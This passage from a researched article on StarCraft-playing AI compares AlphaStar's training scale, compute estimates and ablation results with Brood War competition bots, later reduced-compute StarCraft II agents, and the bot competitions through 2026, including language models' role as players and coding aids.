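Competitions tested how well finished bots played, while AlphaStar played its games as part of its training. Bot authors also tested their programs privately, but nobody counted those games. The totals also exclude the SSCAIT ladder, which ran for most of the year. At the pace of the 2017/18 tournament, one game every 6.7 minutes, the ladder would have added about 70,000 games a year. A few years of ladder games would bring the bots' total above 192,000, still far below AlphaStar's hundreds of millions.

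Some earlier projects also worked at a larger scale than the competitions. Facebook's build-order network trained on 2.8 million games, and Tencent's TStarBot1 ran 1,920 games at once, a hundredth as many as AlphaStar.

Most competition bots could not have made use of AlphaStar's resources. If a bot only learns which of its five openings to play, a few hundred games against an opponent are usually enough, and a million more would not teach it new openings. Nobody can measure the value of AlphaStar's extra training by matching it against Skynet or SAIDA, because those bots played Brood War and AlphaStar played StarCraft II.

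### Estimates of computing and cost

Commenters on *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tried to estimate how many arithmetic operations AlphaStar's training took. One estimate multiplies the number of agents, the TPUs per agent, the running time and the TPU's advertised speed, then assumes that the TPUs worked at 33% of that speed:

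12 × 32 × 3.8 million seconds × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations.

Another commenter, Robi Rahman, corrected this to 6 × 10²², arguing that the calculation had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold several of them. The *Nature* paper supports the higher figure. Each agent used 128 TPU cores to play and 128 to learn, a total of 256, and a device had eight cores, so the 32 "TPUs" were eight-core devices. The 33% is still an assumption.

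The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) estimated the cost from Google's rental price of $8 per TPU per hour:

384 × $8 × 24 × 44 = $3,244,032.

This is what an outside customer would have paid for the TPUs. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the processors that ran the games. Google's own cost was probably different. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* explains that Google may pay less per hour than its customers do, but also paid to develop the chips.

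### What AlphaStar took from earlier work

Oriol Vinyals coached Overmind at Berkeley and played against Skynet in 2011. He later worked at Google Brain and then DeepMind, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, and became one of AlphaStar's two leaders. Unlike Overmind, AlphaStar learned its strategies from replays and playing against itself.

The *Nature* paper cites earlier work including Overmind, Buro's ORTS engine, the SparCraft simulator and the bot competitions. It also cites Justesen and Risi, whose network imitated only experts' production decisions. AlphaStar imitated every action, including where to click and how long to wait before looking again, so it did not need a separate program to carry out its plans.

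The statistic z resembles the lists that Weber and Mateas used to predict strategies in 2009, but DeepMind used it to make AlphaStar practise many strategies of its own.

Researchers had already seen competition bots beat each other in cycles, and DeepMind designed the league with this problem in mind. Counting only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, DeepMind found around three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were improving overall.

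Like COMA's units in small Brood War battles, AlphaStar also learned with a critic that had more information than the player. During training, the critic could use the opponent's view to estimate who was winning. In one of DeepMind's tests, agents trained this way won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without the opponent's view.

AlphaStar chose its actions directly from its network's output instead of adopting search, so errors in a combat simulator could not affect its choices.

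### DeepMind's judgement of earlier bots

Vinyals and colleagues write that "No StarCraft bots have defeated professional players, or even high-level casual players". The claim about professional players agrees with nearly all the recorded matches. The main exception is the game Overmind won against Vinyals himself.

The second part is fair if "defeated" means winning regularly, but too strong if a single win counts, because bots had won some games against medium players and one against an expert. The paper's evidence is a report on competitions in 2014 and 2015, which does not cover later bots such as SAIDA.

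DeepMind also objected that the best bots had superhuman abilities, such as making tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewing the whole map at once. Some bots were that fast, including tscmoo, which made 19,000 actions a minute against Song. Competition bots played under the fog of war, so they couldn't see the whole map, but they saw everything in view of their units at once, while a person has to move the camera. The first version of AlphaStar had the same advantage when it beat TLO and MaNa.

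In January, DeepMind had also written that earlier systems relied on simplified maps or restricted rules. This was true of some StarCraft II research, but the main Brood War competitions used the full rules and maps made for human players. Bot developers also had no reason to slow their programs down, since the opposing programs were just as free to act quickly.

### Speed, camera and repeated play

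DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in the December matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed or its view of the map. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that TLO's figure was high partly because of how he used his keyboard. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar sometimes made more effective actions in a short burst than either player. This weakens the comparison of averages, because a few seconds of fast, precise commands can decide a battle.

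After the matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera. It scored nearly as well as the original in DeepMind's internal ratings, but in an exhibition game MaNa beat a prototype that had trained for only seven days. One game against an agent with so little training doesn't show whether the original's wider view had helped it win. In a later test, networks trained only to imitate people won 96% of their games against the level 7 built-in player without a camera and 87% with one.

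The second version always used a camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, though the game's own measure could count each of these as up to three actions. As Zerg, it averaged 259 actions per minute, while its human opponents averaged 317. But it could select any group of units anywhere on the map, and it received exact information that people have to estimate or remember, such as when a visible unit could attack again. Wünsch considered the conditions fair, although he was also an author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on what makes such a match fair.

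On Battle.net, opponents also had little chance to study AlphaStar's habits, the usual way people had beaten bots, because they did not know who they were playing. DeepMind stopped testing a version from an earlier stage of training after players began to identify it. DeepMind says the results do not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly. MaNa wrote that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* pointed out that the Grandmaster rank did not mean AlphaStar could beat the very best players.

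In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found games among DeepMind's published replays in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with a cannon rush. They noticed that AlphaStar rarely scouted well and often failed to anticipate such attacks. Aiur had used the cannon rush in Brood War in 2012.

### What each part of the training contributed

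Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of their method by adding them one at a time. These tests used only Protoss and one map, and ran for 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what each agent processed in the final training. A higher rating means a stronger player, and a bot that does nothing has a rating of 0:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
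| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters | 1,824 |

The agent trained without human data rated far below the easiest built-in player, which had a rating of 418 on this scale. DeepMind's 2017 networks had failed in much the same way, and playing more games helps little if an agent learns nothing from nearly all of them.

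Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when the agent just started from the imitation network, and much more when the researchers also kept the agent close to human play.

The choice of opponents also affected how much an agent forgot, which a rating alone doesn't measure. An agent that trained only against its latest self had a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of one trained against the usual mix of opponents. But its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with around 70% for the other methods.

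AlphaStar's imitation networks were better than 84% of ranked players on Battle.net before playing any games in AlphaStar's training league. Han and colleagues place them in Battle.net's Diamond league. Tencent's TStarBots usually lost to Platinum and Diamond players, although one of them had trained on millions of games. The large collection of replays and a network that could learn from it therefore account for much of AlphaStar's advantage over earlier programs.

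League training then raised AlphaStar to the top 0.5% of players after 27 days and the top 0.15% after 44. DeepMind did not repeat the full training with fewer machines, so these results cannot show how much of the improvement required 192,000 simultaneous games.

### Agents trained with less

At Tencent, Han and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with one race, 144 graphics processors and 6,720 simultaneous games. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks. Each time the exploiters restarted from the imitation network, they had too little computing power to catch up with the main agent before the next restart.

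The group then changed its method, training separate imitation networks on different kinds of human games so that some exploiters specialised in particular units or in rushing with workers. Other exploiters could continue from an earlier version instead of starting over. The researchers also taught the main agent six hand-written rules, such as building anti-air units after seeing enemy flyers. The resulting agent, TStarBot-X, won 35 of 36 games against four Master and Grandmaster players, although the two Master players did not usually play Zerg.

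In *SCC* (2020), Wang, Song and colleagues at the Beijing company inspir.ai used no hand-written rules. They found that 4,638 replays were enough to train an imitation network that won more than 70% of its games against the level 7 built-in player. To speed up the league, they started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a particular human strategy. This produced exploiters that were good at an early attack with Reapers, fast Terran soldiers, and the main agent learned to stop it. At a live event in June 2020, their agent beat the professionals TIME and TooDming 2–0 each.

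Huang's group at Tencent built ROA-Star, which addressed AlphaStar's weak scouting. Part of its network predicted the opponent's hidden units, buildings and upgrades, and the agent received a reward when scouting improved the prediction. Brood War researchers had rarely shown that such predictions helped a bot win. In Huang's tests, adding the prediction and the scouting reward to an AlphaStar-style agent raised its win rate from 22% to 52% against one specialised opponent, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three others.

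| | AlphaStar, second version | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League training | All races | Zerg against Zerg | Terran against Terran | Protoss against Protoss |
| Replays | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 | 120,938 |
| Simultaneous games | 16,000 per agent | 6,720 in total | 1,000 per agent | 2,400 per agent |
| Days in the league | 44 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Results against people | Above 99.8% of ranked players | 35–1 against Master and Grandmaster players | 4–0 against professionals | 35–30 against professionals |

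ROA-Star faced the hardest test because three of its four professional opponents played it 20 times each and could look for weaknesses. Its win rate fell as they became familiar with its play, but it won 32 of those 60 games. It also beat herO, then ranked second among Protoss players, 3–2.

The reductions in computing resources are smaller than they first appear. Huang and colleagues write that ROA-Star used "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar", but by their own figures it ran about one seventh as many simultaneous games per agent and used slightly more processor cores. All three projects also trained on only one matchup, while AlphaStar had to learn all of them. SCC played without a camera or a fixed limit on how fast it could act. Wang and colleagues consider its average of about 400 actions per minute comparable to that of top players, but Huang's group thinks it was much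 too fast.

SCC beat professionals using 1,000 simultaneous games per agent, about half as many as TStarBot1 used when it lost to ordinary players in 2018. SCC trained several agents for much longer, so it used more training in total, but the main difference was that it started from human replays and trained in a league. Training methods therefore explain most of the improvement from the programs of 2018 to professional level. Scale also mattered, as Tencent's failed reproduction shows, and scale probably helped AlphaStar master three races without hand-written rules.

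Other researchers have worked without a large league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained agents only on recorded human games, and these agents won 90% of their games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. Small groups using modest hardware have produced much weaker agents. The single network in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) took several days to train and could compete with some of the built-in players. Liu, Pang and colleagues continued the Nanjing group's work with macro actions in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, and also tested their agent against the built-in player.

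Researchers have also combined StarCraft II agents with language models. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, uses one to adjust an agent's behaviour during a game. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that research has focused on two-player matches, although StarCraft II supports up to 12 players.

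## The competitions and bots after AlphaStar, 2019 to 2026

The bot competitions continued after AlphaStar, which barely changed how their entrants worked. Facebook and Samsung stopped competing in 2019, and the number of entrants fell. Hobbyists kept improving their Brood War bots, and AIIDE announced another competition for 2026. AlphaStar could not have entered these Brood War competitions because it plays only StarCraft II.

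### Reactions in 2019

Churchill and Kelly ended their presentation of the 2019 AIIDE results with the question "What About AlphaStar?" They compared the 369 million Canadian dollars in the annual budget of their university, Memorial, with DeepMind's 2018 loss of 761 million, and called it "impossible to catch up to their scale". The comparison exaggerates the gap, since DeepMind's loss covered all its research. Renting the TPUs for AlphaStar's final training from Google would have cost about 3 million US dollars, which was still far more than a hobbyist could spend on a bot.

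An AI researcher made a similar point in The Conversation's *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield* when the *Nature* paper appeared that October. People working alone had written nine of the 13 bots in the latest tournament, while DeepMind's paper had 42 authors. The researcher's further claim that these 42 greatly outnumbered everyone else in the world building StarCraft bots is doubtful, because SSCAIT alone had 45 bots two months later.

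AIIDE lost entrants in 2019. Twenty-one authors or teams registered, but only 11 submitted a bot, compared with 19 new entries the year before. Facebook and Samsung sent nothing new and withdrew their earlier bots. Churchill and Kelly give no reason for this, so it is unclear whether AlphaStar contributed. Academic interest had probably weakened earlier. The organisers of a workshop on real-time games at the same conference write that they widened it to all strategy games "a few years ago", hoping for more papers (AIIDE, 2020).

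### Which competitions continued

The numbers of bots in this table come from *tournament history*, a page by Steamhammer's author, Jay Scott. SSCAIT editions again appear under the year they began:

| Year | AIIDE bots | AIIDE winner | AIIDE runner-up | SSCAIT bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | Locutus | PurpleWave | 45 |
| 2020 | 13 | Stardust | PurpleWave | 56 |
| 2021 | 10 | Stardust | BananaBrain | 55 |
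| 2022 | 11 | BananaBrain | Stardust | 57 |
| 2023 | 9 | BananaBrain | Stardust | – |

AIIDE had 10 bots in 2024 and 11 in 2025. With fewer bots, Churchill could run more games per pair. Each pair played 290 times in 2023, compared with 110 in 2017. The game is still Brood War, and authors still have to publish their code. AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* describes the 2026 event as the eighteenth, although it is the seventeenth if the 2010 event was the first.

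The CIG competition became the CoG competition in 2019, when the conference changed its name to the IEEE Conference on Games. It still had 27 bots that year, and PurpleWave won. In 2020 it had only eight, four of them carried over from 2019, according to the IEEE CoG StarCraft AI Competition's *2020 Result* (2020). Stardust won. In 2022 BananaBrain came first, ahead of PurpleWave and Stardust. According to the competition's *2022 Result* (2022), the organisers had dropped MetaBot, an old bot that they suspected of stalling the 2021 tournament. They also prepared a competition for 2023, but Bae's list of results on the competition's website ends with 2022.

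SSCAIT's annual tournament seems to have stopped after the edition that began in December 2022. Scott's list includes no later edition, though it covers AIIDE up to October 2025, and he describes SSCAIT in the past tense. A shortage of bots probably wasn't the reason, since the last edition had more bots than any other since 2018.

Its community also organised its own matches. A mix-up over the maps, discovered after the 2020/21 final, had probably kept Stardust and the newcomer Monster from playing at full strength. The result stood, but a commentator and another fan arranged a best-of-nine rematch with help from PurpleWave's author and announced it in *AI showmatch monster vs stardust*.

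Authors can also test their bots on BASIL, an automated Brood War ladder with Elo ratings. Scott used it to prepare for AIIDE 2022. In *AIIDE 2022 what Steamhammer learned*, he explains that a mass Zergling attack had been Steamhammer's best opening against BananaBrain on BASIL. He guessed that a similar but more efficient opening would do better and gave the bot hints to try both. The more efficient opening worked better, but it won only occasionally, when BananaBrain expanded too early.

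### The strongest bots since 2019

In October 2019, Scientific American contrasted AlphaStar's neural networks with the hard-coded rules of most competition bots. The best Brood War bots continued to rely on such rules.

Bruce Nielsen, a software engineer in Denmark, based his bot Locutus on Steamhammer. It won AIIDE in 2019, winning 90.2% of its games. Locutus usually built a strong economy and an army of basic units. Nielsen told Churchill and Kelly that nearly everything it did followed either a fixed opening or a rule. For example, if the enemy could make invisible units, Locutus made a mobile detector.

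PurpleWave, by Dan Gant, came second with 88.9%. It chose an opening, a mid-game plan and a late-game army, and learned which combinations worked against each opponent. Its route planning accounted for enemy fire, so a retreating unit could go around a group of Dragoons instead of taking the shortest way home. Flying units steered by potential fields, as Overmind's Mutalisks had in 2010. Gant described most of the bot as rule-based, but hesitated to call it hard-coded because the rules were flexible.

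Churchill and Kelly judged these two bots stronger than any earlier entrants. They thought Samsung's SAIDA, which had won 96% of its games in 2018, would have come third.

### Stardust wins without learning

Nielsen then wrote Stardust, which won both CoG and AIIDE in 2020. It used only Zealots, Dragoons and, when it needed detectors, Observers. Scott checked the files that the AIIDE bots saved that year and found that 11 of the 13 bots had recorded something about their games. The other two were Stardust and the last-place bot, EggBot.

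In the comments under Scott's post, *AIIDE 2020*, Nielsen called learning a "crutch" he had relied on in Locutus. If a bot can switch away from an opening that keeps losing, its author has less reason to find out why it loses. Locutus had also lost games by trying openings that make sense only in rare situations. But Nielsen admitted that Stardust was predictable and so "extremely vulnerable" to a prepared opponent. Stardust recognised enemy strategies mainly by counting units at fixed times, so an opponent that built slightly earlier or later could avoid the right reaction or provoke a wrong one.

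Gant wrote that Stardust could win even against the correct counter. His own bot, PurpleWave, could open with Dark Templars and gain a lead of 20 supply, or ten Dragoons, and still lose because Stardust positioned its army and fought so well. He concluded that execution mattered more than strategy at this level, and that one to three openings were enough if the bot reacted well.

The 2021 results support him. According to the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, Stardust won 1,291 of its 1,350 games, or 95.6%. Of its 59 losses, 24 were to BananaBrain, by Johan de Jong. BananaBrain does learn, and for each game it records the map, its own strategy, the strategy it recognised in the opponent, and the result. In 2020 de Jong also gave it records of earlier games against six opponents, and the file on Stardust was by far the largest.

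### Familiar weaknesses

BananaBrain overtook Stardust in 2022. In 2023 BananaBrain won 84.5% of its games and Stardust won 83.4%. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Stardust won 52% of the games between them.

Stardust's results in 2023 depended heavily on the map. Each pair of bots played 29 games on each of the ten maps. On Destination, Stardust won 14% of its games against BananaBrain and none against PurpleWave. On another map, it won 86% against BananaBrain and 76% against PurpleWave. Scott calls Stardust "strong but not resilient" in *AIIDE 2023*. He suggests that Destination's two bridges make a second base easy to defend, so Stardust's big attack fails there. He had no explanation for a second map where it did badly.

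PurpleWave came third that year but won only 29% of its games against Microwave, a Zerg bot that finished sixth. Microwave records its last 200 games against each opponent. It had used the same fast Zergling opening in 167 of those against PurpleWave and won 84% of the 167. The early Zergling rush had won competitions in 2015, and PurpleWave still could not reliably stop it.

Two learning bots could also keep adapting to each other. Dragon, a Terran bot, learned that attacking Steamhammer with a large group of workers worked well. Steamhammer then switched to openings that stopped the attack, and Dragon searched for a new weakness, sometimes returning to the worker attack later.

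None of this shows how the bots would do against strong human players. Churchill writes on the home page of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition that the best human players "still have the upper hand". The organisers of the IEEE CoG StarCraft AI Competition (2022) use the same words, so this is probably a standard introduction rather than a finding from new matches. Neither mentions a bot that has beaten a professional at Brood War. Stardust's record of 95.6% doesn't show that it could beat one, since SAIDA did equally well in 2018, when Churchill judged the best professionals to be far ahead.

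### Evolving a network for production

A few researchers have continued to work on macromanagement in Brood War. In *NeuroPAL*, O'Connor, Lee and Parker (2025) used neuroevolution. This approach scores each neural network in a population by letting it play, then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next generation. Their method, NEAT, changes both the connections in a network and their weights. Unlike the network that Justesen and Risi put in UAlbertaBot, their networks did not learn from human replays.

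The network receives 1,312 numbers, which represent a 32-by-32-square picture of part of the map and nine extra rows of values such as resources. Of its 70 outputs, 56 stand for Terran units and upgrades, 12 for commands such as attacking or scouting, and two for a position on the map. Code from Steamhammer carries out the network's choices.

A network's score in a few games depends partly on luck, but playing many games with every network takes a long time. O'Connor and colleagues therefore tested each network in 10 games for 15 generations, then in 50 games for one generation. Until the next long test, they adjusted the short scores by

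adjusted score = short score × (long score / best long score)

If a network scores 3,000 in its 10 games but scored only 60% as much as the best network in the last long test, its adjusted score is 1,800. This adjustment makes a lucky result count for less if the network did badly in the long test.

With these long tests, the networks began to play effectively within about 20,000 evaluations, while ordinary NEAT needed at least 40,000. The saving in games may be less than half. Over 16 generations, the new method plays 15 × 10 + 50 = 200 games per network, while ordinary NEAT would play 160 if it always used 10. If an evaluation means testing one network once, the totals are about 250,000 and 400,000 games, a saving of 38%.

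Some networks learned to build Barracks close to the enemy's base, which shortens the route for an early attack. But they played only as Terran against the game's built-in Terran AI on one map, which is a much easier test than the AIIDE competition.

### Language models as players and programmers

Language models can also choose a strategy in StarCraft II, but they are too slow to control every unit, so ordinary code carries out their decisions. *TextStarCraft II*, an environment for testing them, summarizes the state of the game in short text. *Adaptive Command* (2025) reports that models trained further for this task played about as well as people in the Gold league. That is one league below Platinum, whose players usually beat Tencent's bots in 2018, and far below AlphaStar's level.

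*Adaptive Command* describes a system, built on this environment, that helps a person play. The player might say, "I want to play a sky army style", and the language model suggests a change, such as moving to Mutalisks. If the player agrees, the program adjusts a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that gives the orders in the game. Part of this tree came from code that hobbyists shared through AI Arena, the StarCraft II bot ladder.

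The researchers tested the system with four novices, four intermediate players and four experts. Each person played three games with the assistant and three without it, always as Zerg against the level 6 built-in player. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers report that the assistant significantly improved players' decisions, especially those of novices. But each group played only 12 games with the assistant, so one win changes its win rate by about eight percentage points. A person also approved every change of plan, so the test does not measure how well the models play alone.

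Language models may have had a larger effect on Brood War by helping people write bots. Scott submitted a new version of Steamhammer to AIIDE in October 2026. On his *Steamhammer* (2026) page, he reports a BASIL rating of 2929 for the bot as Zerg and 2806 when it plays a random race. The random-race rating was lower than the previous version's. Scott thought the bot now played better, and he attributed the lower rating to the fact that "the opposition has improved rapidly in recent months". He suspects that other bot authors were using AI to write code. The lower rating is consistent with stronger opposition, since Elo measures a bot only against its current opponents, but it cannot show how those opponents improved.

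Scott had long recommended beginning with an existing bot, but he now tells newcomers that with AI coding they "can start anywhere". His list of unfinished work for Steamhammer still includes better control of Mutalisks, the unit Overmind used to win in 2010.
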